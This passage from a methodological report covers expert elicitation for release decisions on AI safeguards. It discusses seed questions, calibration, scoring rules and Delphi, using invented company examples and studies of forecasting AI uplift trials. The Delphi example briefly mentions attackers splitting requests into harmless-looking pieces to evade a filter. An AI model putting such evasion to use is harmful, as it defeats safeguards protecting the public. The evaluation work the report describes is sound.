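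The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups of near-strangers who had heard each person speak for about a minute. Peer ratings also increased with years of experience. But they were only weakly related to accuracy, and none of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, which is fair as practical advice, but their data do not show that status is worthless. The better-regarded experts were slightly more accurate in nine of the twelve comparisons. With a group of 20, a correlation must be about 0.44 to reach significance, so studies of workshops this size could easily have missed a modest relationship.

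Other evidence also counts against choosing experts by reputation. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, review research in which weighting experts by their scientific citations could give combined answers with unacceptably low statistical accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, in which participants' titles (such as Dr or Mr), affiliations and ages made no clear difference to performance. Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who had not, so some research experience may help even if a long list of papers does not.

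Specialists may even forecast less accurately in their own field. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, forecasters were more optimistic about experiments in their own speciality than about others. Their forecasts in their own speciality were also slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. An engineer who builds filters might similarly be too optimistic about how well filters work.

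Careful recruitment did not guarantee good judges at the WHO either. In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) found that only four of the 72 experts gave ranges that passed a conventional test of calibration, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. Nobody could have identified those four from their CVs. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the low scores to the facilitators working remotely and the experts having never done this kind of exercise before.

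### What makes a good seed question

A seed question should require the same kind of thinking as the target question, which general-knowledge questions do not. Colson and Cooke give the population of Venice as an example of what not to ask. Experts do no better than other people on such questions, and their scores do not predict how well they will judge uncertain quantities in their own field.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, sort seed questions by field and by whether the outcome is in the future. The AI safeguard examples here are invented.

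| Field | Outcome still to come | Outcome already recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | Most desirable: the result of a safeguard test that finishes next month | Reasonably desirable: an unpublished result from last year's test |
| Adjacent to the target | Reasonably desirable: the result of a forthcoming uplift trial | Last resort: the result of an old uplift trial |

Future outcomes make better seed questions because nobody can look them up. Colson and Cooke describe a study on invasive species in the Great Lakes whose organisers managed to use only such questions. They asked nine experts 13 seed questions about fish catches, angling, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, using figures that US government agencies were about to release. The target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and in an imagined world where ships had never brought invasive species into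 the lakes. All nine experts had strong credentials, yet their calibration scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45.

Most studies have to use some seed questions about past outcomes, so the facilitator has to stop reviewers from finding the answers. In the WHO study, facilitators asked the seed questions in one-to-one telephone interviews. The experts had not seen the questions beforehand and could not consult other sources. Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator be present, at least on a video call, whenever the outcomes are already known. Supervision matters more now that a reviewer can get an AI model to search the internet in seconds. The facilitator also has to keep the answers out of the briefing papers.

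The seed questions should also use the same answer format as the target question, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a percentage. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They also warn that when a percentage is close to 0 or 100, reviewers tend to give the limit itself as a percentile. A good filter might let through only 0.1% of requests, so it may be better for the facilitator to ask how many of 100,000 requests got through.

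Cooke originally recommended 8 to 10 seed questions. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for an exercise with up to 35 target questions and a workshop lasting at least a day, though they base this on experience, not experiments. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* gives 8 to 15 as typical and reports that using more has not significantly changed the weights.

A small set of questions separates good reviewers from bad ones only roughly. Colson and Cooke calculate that if a well-calibrated expert gives ten 90% ranges, three or more will miss the true value about 7% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an overconfident reviewer whose ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time will miss two or fewer of the ten about 38% of the time, and so look acceptable. Asking 15 questions and rejecting anyone who misses four or more works better, but that reviewer would still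 pass about 30% of the time.

Hanea and Nane recommend a dry run with one or two specialists to find ambiguous wording. The decision-makers should also see what kinds of seed question the facilitator plans to use. If they do not believe that good performance on the seed questions is evidence of good performance on the target questions, they will reject the weights, and it is better to learn this before the experts are scored.

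### Five draft questions about safeguards

The invented company from the previous section wants estimates of S, the percentage of scripted misuse attempts that get substantial prohibited help in the 60 days after release. Its facilitator could draw seed questions from unpublished tests, bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws), uplift trials and transparency reports. The facilitator needs to check each of the five drafts below, which are also invented, for leakage (a reviewer may already know the answer), ageing (the models or safeguards may have changed too much) and distance (the question may require different knowledge from estimating S).

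*"An outside laboratory will finish testing the company's current model next week. What percentage of its scripted attempts will the graders mark as getting substantial prohibited help?"* This question is the closest of the five to S, especially if both use the same marking scheme. Leakage is the main danger, because company staff and the laboratory's testers may have seen interim results. The facilitator should ask who has had access and exclude those people from the question or the panel. Ageing is slight, but the current model's safeguards may differ from the new model's in the respect that matters.

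*"In the company's private bug bounty last year, how many hours passed before someone submitted an entry that met all the conditions for the top prize?"* The answer is likely to have leaked unless the bounty was confidential, because winners talk and the company may have announced the result. It also goes out of date quickly, since both the filters and testers' AI tools have improved. The question concerns the fastest of many contestants competing for money, whereas S is an average over fixed scripts. If nobody won, the question has no numerical answer, so the facilitator must check that someone did before using it.

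*"Of the safeguard flaws that outsiders reported to the company last year and that it confirmed, what percentage had it fixed within 30 days?"* Reviewers who know the repair process have a partly legitimate advantage here, because quick repairs would lower S during the 60 days. But staff who handled the reports would know the answer. If the repair team has been reorganised, last year's figure would be a poor guide to this year's. The question also leaves out how many flaws outsiders will find, which probably matters more to S than how quickly the company fixes them.

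*"In a forthcoming trial, what percentage of novices with access to an AI model will complete all the assigned laboratory tasks?"* Blinding can keep leakage low because the staff do not know which group each participant is in. Ageing is a serious problem. The trial in the next part of this section cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR. Distance is a worse problem, because a trial of a model without its safeguards shows what the safeguards have to prevent but not whether they do.

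The choice of trial could also decide which reviewers look competent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI study of computer-based work, found large benefits for novices. A reviewer who expects AI to help a great deal would do well on a seed question from that study and badly on one from a laboratory trial. Small trials also give noisy results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that individual submissions could substantially affect the group averages in a 20-participant trial commissioned by the model's developer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another trial that was too small to give statistically significant results.

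*"How many accounts will the company's next transparency report say it banned for attempted weapons-related misuse in the last quarter?"* This draft is the weakest of the five, although it would be the easiest to obtain. The company will publish the answer on a known date, and only the staff who compile the report could leak it. But the figure depends on how many users the company has, how hard it looks for misuse and how it counts linked accounts. A rise could mean more misuse or better detection. A reviewer could also predict the number well by extending the trend from earlier reports, without understanding the safeguards.

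A panel would need ten more questions, preferably from several organisations, to reach 15. If the company supplies all the answers, it can choose cases in which its safeguards did well, and optimistic reviewers will then earn the highest scores. An independent facilitator should collect more candidate questions than necessary and choose among them without the company's help, including both cases in which safeguards failed and cases in which they held.

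### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

No company has published a seed-question exercise on safeguards. The closest test comes from biology, where forecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial mentioned in the previous section.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

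Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. They had objectives but no instructions on how to meet them, and could try as often as they liked. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Scientists judged the samples against criteria the team had set in advance, without knowing which group each sample came from.

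Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out either a large handicap or a considerable benefit from AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

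Parry and colleagues collected predictions from three groups before the results were known. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, usually on subjects outside their profession.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
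| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they found it hard to remember how difficult these tasks are for a beginner. The trial's designers made a similar mistake. When they calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which were further from the actual rates than the median forecasts were.

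The numbers are too small to judge the forecasts precisely. In the internet group, five successes among 76 people are compatible with an underlying success rate of about 3% to 15%, so the overall forecast of 12% was not clearly wrong. In the AI group, four successes among 77 people suggest a rate no higher than about 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain too. Virologists' forecasts for the AI group differed from everyone else's with a p-value of 0.065, just missing the usual threshold for significance. Superforecasters' forecasts did not differ significantly from those of the two expert groups combined, with p-values of 0.727 for the internet group and 0.239 for the AI group. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their forecasters, superforecasters gave the lowest median forecasts and virologists the highest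 in more than 75% of the resamples. They call this ordering robust, which overstates a result that may have failed in almost a quarter of the resamples.

They then scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If scores were unrelated to profession, a top 15 with no virologists would occur only about 1.5% of the time. This is better evidence against the virologists than the comparison of medians, but the 12 questions were much less informative than 12 independent seeds would be, because anyone who overestimated novices in general would probably have missed several answers for that reason. The cut-off at the top fifth was also arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge.

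The most useful finding for a panel is that selecting the most accurate forecasters by these scores removed only part of the disagreement about the larger question. That question was the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before the results came out, the median estimate was 0.3% among all forecasters and 0.18% among the best 15. The middle half of all the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Among the best 15, it ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, still more than a 70-fold spread.

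The spread narrowed considerably after participants learned the result. In the follow-up three months later, the median among the best 15 fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six of the 15 lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised theirs. But participants had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from seeing those forecasts.

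The forecasters regarded the trial as relevant to the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that half the participants had completed the core tasks, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% had done so. Parry and colleagues also asked them to predict the results of future trials of the same design. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, one extra success raises the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the result could easily fall outside that range even if the forecasters were right about the underlying rate.

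## Eliciting well-calibrated ranges and probabilities

Once the panel and the seed questions are ready, the facilitator in Cooke's original procedure meets each reviewer alone, trains them if necessary, and works through a practice question before the real ones. A careful facilitator asks what evidence points toward a high answer and what points toward a low one before asking for a figure, and doesn't suggest any figures. The facilitator then restates the answer in other words: "So you see one chance in twenty that more than a quarter of the attempts succeed?" A reviewer who is surprised by the restatement should change the number.

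### Two ways to ask for a range

With fixed percentiles, the facilitator chooses the probabilities, usually 5%, 50% and 95%, and the reviewer supplies the values.

Reviewers make typical mistakes with this format. Hanea and Nane give the example of someone who answers 3, 3 and 10 for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Taken literally, this puts a 45% probability on exactly 3, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity. Small counts cause a related problem. Suppose an expert is asked how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased and gives a median of one. The only lower whole number is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero implies a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. In both cases the facilitator has to explain the problem and ask again.

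The four-step question lets the reviewer choose the probability too. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on specialists in public health and ecology. The reviewer gives:

1. the lowest value that is realistically possible
2. the highest value that is realistically possible
3. a best guess
4. their confidence, as a percentage, that the range from step 1 to step 2 contains the truth

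One reviewer may be 60% confident in a range and another 95%, so the facilitator can't compare the ranges directly. The usual solution is to stretch or shrink each one to a common confidence level. If *l*, *u* and *b* are the lowest value, highest value and best guess, *c* is the stated confidence and *t* is the common level, then

new lower limit = b − (b − l) × t/c

new upper limit = b + (u − b) × t/c

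Suppose a reviewer's best guess for some percentage is 12, and they are 60% confident that the true value lies between 6 and 30. To widen this to an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 12 − 6 × 80/60 = 4, and the upper limit becomes 12 + 18 × 80/60 = 36.

This arithmetic is a convenience, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative percentage, which the facilitator sets to zero. It also assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the range's width. If the reviewer's beliefs follow a bell curve, the right multiplier is about 1.52, and the stretched range is too narrow. The reviewer should therefore see the new range and correct it if it is wrong. Participants in the Great Barrier Reef study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, could do this when they revised their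 answers in a second round.

A more basic limitation, according to the same study, is that the four-step question does not specify whether the best guess is a median, a mean or the most likely value, or how the probability outside the range is split between values above and below it. Turning the answers into a probability distribution therefore requires further questions or assumptions.

### How often the ranges contain the truth

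Researchers usually test a format by its hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) asked members of the public in Canada and the United States to estimate percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tried a third format. The researchers divided the whole temperature scale into intervals, and people forecast a city's high temperature a month ahead by giving each interval a probability, with a total of 100%.

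| Study | People | Format | Intended hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | 21, 24 and 34 in three studies | Four-step | 80% | 68% |
| *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, first round | 76 | Four-step | 80% | 69% |
| Mandel and colleagues | 179, 217 and 154 in three experiments | Four-step | 80% | 65%, 67% and 62% |
| Haran and colleagues, first experiment | 103 | One 90% range | 90% | 74% |
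| Same experiment | Same 103 | 5th and 95th percentiles | 90% | 74% |
| Same experiment | Same 103 | Probability for every interval | 90% | 88% |
| Haran and colleagues, second experiment | 24 | One 90% range | 90% | 29% |
| Same experiment | 92 others | Probability for every interval | 90% | 74% |

The four-step ranges fell short of their target by 11 to 18 percentage points, and the percentile ranges by 16. These similar shortfalls don't show that the formats are equally good, because the people, questions and targets all differed. None of these experiments tested both formats on the same questions.

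Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared a four-step question with a three-step one, in which the researcher sets the confidence level in advance. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the real benefit could be anything from negligible to very large.

The evidence for asking people to give a probability to every interval, the format with the best results in the table, is weaker than the percentages suggest. Everyone in an experiment forecast the temperature for much the same days, so one unusual week could have changed every hit rate. In the first two experiments, the true temperatures also lay near the middle of the scale shown, which may have guided people's answers. A third experiment included extreme values, and overconfidence fell there too. People also implied wider ranges when the scale was divided into larger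 intervals. A facilitator who uses this format in effect hints to reviewers which values are reasonable.

In 2021, Hanea and colleagues still listed the best question format as an open research problem, so the choice depends largely on how the organisers will use the answers. If they need a full distribution or plan to use Cooke's scores, percentiles are the practical choice. If the release rule depends on a single threshold, the facilitator can also ask directly for the probability of exceeding it, and query any reviewer whose percentiles and probability are inconsistent.

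### Overconfidence, anchoring and practice

Every format in the table produced ranges that were clearly too narrow in at least one experiment. In older experiments, ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time often did so only 30% to 60% of the time. People seem to do worst when asked for ranges they are nearly certain contain the truth. Mandel and colleagues describe earlier research in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. Decisions about safeguards usually depend on the tails of the distribution, where people's judgment is least reliable.

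Experts also give overconfident ranges. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* compared information technology professionals with students at the University of California, San Diego, on questions about the industry and the university. Experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and these effects cancelled out, leaving experts and novices about equally overconfident. Both groups expected the experts to be much less overconfident. A safeguards engineer may therefore deserve more trust than an outsider about where S is likely to fall, but not about how far off the estimate could be.

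In the reef study, women's 80% ranges had a median hit rate of 81%, against 61% for men, though women's ranges were also somewhat wider. One study is a poor reason to adjust anyone's numbers by gender, but it is a reason to check who gets nominated, since participants recommended more than twice as many male experts as female ones.

Experts on AI risk also differ in how well they think they can judge their own uncertainty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity specialists for estimates with confidence intervals and found that their confidence in judging their own uncertainty varied greatly. The specialists' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

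Anchoring may contribute to overconfidence. People who anchor start from a number they have in mind and adjust too little. If a reviewer begins with a best guess of 8%, the limits of the range may end up too close to 8%. The four-step question therefore asks for the limits first. But Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned people to give their best guess first or last, and the order had no significant effect on the ranges' width, their hit rate or people's confidence in them. Best guesses given last were significantly more accurate in only one of nine comparisons.

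The order of the steps therefore probably doesn't matter, but the experiment didn't test outside anchors. A reviewer who has just read that a model refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts may estimate a success rate close to 8.5% for attackers, even if the target question is about a much harder test. The facilitator can reduce this risk by giving several relevant figures and the conditions under which each was measured, or by giving none.

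Asking for contrary evidence probably helps more than reordering the steps. Haran and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people became less confident after considering evidence against their answers. For S, a facilitator might say, "It is 60 days after release and the result was 40%. What happened?" and then ask the same about a result of 1%.

Reviewers whose ranges are too narrow can train on questions with known answers, see how many of their ranges missed, and widen the next ones. Most guides to elicitation recommend training, but according to Hanea and colleagues the advice comes from good practice and not from formal tests. Apart from some studies of undergraduates, they knew of no formal study showing that training and feedback work in structured protocols. They also knew of none that compared practice questions from the experts' own field with neutral ones about sport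 or weather, and they suggest using both.

Haran and colleagues found that after people had given probabilities for every interval, they considered a broader range of values when they went back to giving ordinary 90% ranges. They did so within the same experiment, so the benefit might not last until a panel meets again months later. A facilitator can at least schedule practice shortly before the real questions. Hanea and Nane mention one way to do this: ask the seed questions first and show reviewers their results before they answer the target questions. This works only for seed questions whose answers are already known.

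### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reviewers may also deliberately distort their answers, for instance to look decisive. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if reviewers expect their best score when they report what they believe.

The best-known proper rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a reviewer believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the score they should expect is

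q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reviewer's report doesn't affect the second term, q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 20% and reports 20% expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 5% raises the expected score to 0.1825, and reporting 0% raises it to 0.20.

Rules that look just as sensible can reward dishonesty. If the facilitator used the plain difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it, the same reviewer would expect a penalty of 0.32 for the honest answer but only 0.20 for saying 0%. Hit rates have a similar flaw, because a reviewer could achieve a perfect 90% by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. The reef study scored accuracy, hit rate and width together, which makes such tricks harder, but it acknowledged that nobody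 had checked whether its scores were proper.

A proper scoring rule encourages people to report their honest probabilities only if they care about their score. A reviewer whose shares will rise if the model is released may accept a slightly worse score to make release more likely.

### Probabilities near one in ten thousand

Reviewers who can distinguish 20% from 40% may have no basis for distinguishing one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. For example, suppose a tester has watched 500 attempts to defeat a safeguard and seen none succeed. This result has a 61% chance of occurring if one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a 95% chance if one in ten thousand does, so it is compatible with both rates, although one implies ten times as many successful attacks. Words like "remote" hide this difference because they could describe either rate. Without relevant experience, people may round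 the probability down to zero or judge it by how easily they can recall a similar disaster.

Frequency wording, such as asking how many of 100,000 requests would get through, can be easier to picture, but Hanea and Nane say only that it may sometimes work. When it fails and an expert insists on 0% as a 5th percentile, analysts usually add a tiny number, such as 0.00000001, so that the software accepts it. This is harmless when the decision depends on values around 20%, but the analyst would be making up part of the answer when the decision depends on the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

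Frequencies also suit repeated events, such as requests to a model, better than single ones, such as the release of a particular model. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for percentiles when a probability can be read as a frequency. For a one-off event, they would still ask for lower and upper bounds, because this may make people think harder, but would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They call the idea that asking for bounds improves the best estimate a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition.

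Reviewers can estimate the probability of a rare event by comparing it with a reference event whose probability is known. For example, the chance of throwing five sixes with five dice is 1 in 7,776. The facilitator asks whether the reviewer would rather bet on five sixes or on the feared event happening within a year, for the same prize. If the reviewer prefers the dice, their probability for the event is below 1 in 7,776, and the facilitator adds a die. The questions continue until the reviewer finds the two bets about equally attractive. This method makes the answer more consistent with the reviewer's other beliefs, but it can't make up for knowledge the reviewer lacks.

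Each step on a logarithmic scale multiplies the probability by ten. On a linear scale one metre long, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand are less than a millimetre apart. On a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 100%, they are as far apart as 10% and 100%. But the scale can create its own anchor, since someone with no idea of the probability may mark the middle, which here is one in a thousand.

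The scale also matters when analysts fill in the distribution between percentiles. Suppose a reviewer's median is one in ten thousand and the 95th percentile is one in a hundred. If analysts spread the 45% probability between these values evenly on an ordinary scale, half of it lies above roughly one in 200, but if they use a logarithmic scale, half lies above one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale when the experts' answers span more than four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000).

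Seed questions are almost useless for checking judgments of very small probabilities. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 15 independent events a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The chance that none of them happens is 99.85% if the reviewer is right, and still 86% if the true probability of each is one in a hundred. A reviewer who was wrong by a factor of 100 would therefore usually get an excellent score. The facilitator would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event at the stated rate. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecast of one in a thousand scores 0.998 and a forecast of one in ten thousand scores 0.9998.

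Even for ordinary ranges, a few questions can't establish that someone is well calibrated. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, designed a test that assumes an expert is badly calibrated until the answers show otherwise, and allows a margin of five percentage points. They conclude that the test needs more than 50 questions to be a good option, but that 10 to 30 is realistic. They applied it to the two best performers among 21 experts in a Japanese nuclear waste study, and neither passed. One of them, whose 90% ranges contained 14 of 16 true values, may well have been calibrated, but 16 questions were too few to show it.

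A panel should therefore avoid tiny probabilities where it can.

### Three answers about S

The invented company's release rule depends on the probability that S, the percentage of scripted misuse attempts that get substantial prohibited help, exceeds 20. This target question does not involve tiny probabilities. The facilitator interviews three reviewers separately. A is on the company's safeguards team, B is an outside tester, and C is an analyst who investigates abuse. All their figures are invented.

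| Reviewer | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | Probability that S exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.04 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.73 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 25 | 0.18 |

The facilitator calculates the probabilities in the last column by turning each set of percentiles into a full distribution, using the method that Hanea and Nane describe for Cooke's model. Because S is a percentage, the distribution runs from 0 to 100. It puts 5% of the probability below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. It spreads the probability evenly within each of these four intervals.

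For C, 20 falls between the median of 8 and the 95th percentile of 25. That interval is 17 points long and contains 0.45 of the probability. If that probability is spread evenly, the 5 points from 20 to 25 contain 0.45 × 5/17 = 0.13. Adding the 0.05 above 25 gives a probability of 0.18 for values above 20.

For B, 20 is halfway between the 5th percentile and the median, so half of the 0.45 probability in that interval lies above 20. Adding the 0.45 between the median and the 95th percentile and the 0.05 above the 95th gives 0.225 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.725.

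A's 95th percentile is 10. If the remaining 0.05 of probability is spread evenly over the 90 points from 10 to 100, 80 of which lie above 20, then A's probability of a value above 20 is 0.05 × 80/90, or about 0.04.

Spreading probability evenly adds as little as possible to what the reviewers said, but it implies that A considers a result between 90 and 91 as likely as one between 10 and 11, which is almost certainly false. A smooth curve would look more natural, but the analyst would have to choose its shape. The facilitator can ask A for the probability that S exceeds 20 and check whether the answer is close to 0.04.

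A and B can hardly both be right about their uncertainty. A's 90% range ends at 10, where B's begins, so unless S is exactly 10, at least one range will miss it. The facilitator knows this before the test starts, but doesn't know which reviewer to doubt.

C's answer is the most sensitive to ordinary overconfidence. If C had given 27 instead of 25 as the 95th percentile, the probability that S exceeds 20 would be 0.22 instead of 0.18. The company's limit for the combined probability is 0.20, so if C were the only reviewer, this change of two percentage points would decide whether the model could be released.

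## Exchanging reasons between rounds: Delphi and IDEA

Reviewers A and B gave ranges for S that meet only at 10%. They may know different things, read the question differently, or draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Separate interviews can't settle this because the reviewers don't see each other's reasons. In an ordinary meeting, the more senior or confident reviewer might prevail even if the other had better reasons. Delphi and IDEA let reviewers exchange reasons while limiting the influence of seniority and confidence.

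### How a Delphi study runs

In a classic Delphi study, the reviewers never meet. The facilitator sends everyone the same questions, and each reviewer privately returns a number and a short reason. The facilitator removes the names and sends back a summary, typically the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons. Each reviewer then answers again, with the same number or a new one. If a reviewer's answer stays far from the rest, the facilitator asks why and includes the explanation in the next summary.

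Suppose five reviewers expect 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 percent of attacks on a safeguard to succeed. The summary gives a median of 10 and a middle half from 8 to 12. It also reports that the reviewer who said 40 expects attackers to split each request into harmless-looking pieces. Reviewers who had not thought of this now have a reason to raise their estimates. A reviewer who knows that the filter reads whole conversations can say so, which gives the reviewer who said 40 a reason to lower theirs. With only the median, that reviewer would have learned that the others disagreed but not why.

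The organisers should decide in advance when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds, often at two or three, or stop once answers barely change between rounds. Continuing until a set share of the panel agrees, as some organisers do, is a poor rule for a safety decision because reviewers soon notice that they can end the exercise by agreeing. If half the panel stays near 5% and the other half near 40%, the decision-maker needs to know about the split.

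### Delphi compared with ordinary meetings

Norman Dalkey tested Delphi at RAND on university students, using factual questions whose answers he could look up. In *The Delphi Method* (1969) he reported that, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the results of later experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. The comparison with plain averages matters more for a company short of time, because averaging the first answers takes almost no time and extra rounds can take weeks. These counts don't show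 how large the improvements were.

A later experiment suggests that they can be small. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (2011), Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong had 227 people estimate ten percentages. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. It was also more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates.

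Most of this evidence comes from people with no stake in the answers and no boss present. Their meetings lacked much of the pressure that Delphi is supposed to remove, so Delphi's advantage could be larger inside a company. The experiments also didn't involve confidential evidence or questions whose answers nobody can check, both of which could reduce that advantage.

### Convergence without better information

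Answers in a Delphi study usually move closer together, but critics have long argued that this proves little. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Harold Sackman objected that the procedure pushes people toward the middle and that the result is then presented as expert agreement.

In *The Delphi Technique* (1971), a study of priorities for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant planted a bogus goal that participants at first rated below average. After false feedback indicated that the group had rated it highly, participants rated it well above average in the next round. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues let 144 students see one another's estimates of facts about Switzerland. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

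Some arithmetic shows why a panel can look more certain while getting worse. Let each of n reviewers make an error with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. Then

typical error of the panel's average = σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

typical spread of the answers = σ√(1 − ρ)

Suppose five reviewers are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their answers is typically wrong by about 4.5 points, and the answers have a spread of 10. Now suppose they influence each other until their errors have a correlation of 0.5, without anyone learning anything. The spread falls to about 7, but the average is now typically wrong by about 7.7. To make up for this, exchanging reasons would have to reduce each reviewer's own error from 10 points to less than 6. Real reviewers have read many of the same papers, so their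 errors are already correlated and they have less independence to lose.

Defenders of Delphi reply that the people who know least tend to change their answers most, which moves the group's answer toward that of the people who know more. This is plausible for factual questions but less reassuring for safeguards, where the reviewer who has found a new attack may be the outlier and everyone else may be wrong.

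The kind of feedback matters. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment saw numbers without reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared people who saw reasons with people who saw only the median and people who simply answered again. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be improvements. A facilitator can therefore send out the reasons and treat the median as optional. Some organisers also drop the goal of agreement. In a variant called Policy Delphi, the facilitator looks for the strongest opposing arguments.

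### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi on a much larger scale. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who answered online in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. The experts rated only risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Between rounds, they saw histograms of the answers and anonymous comments with summaries.

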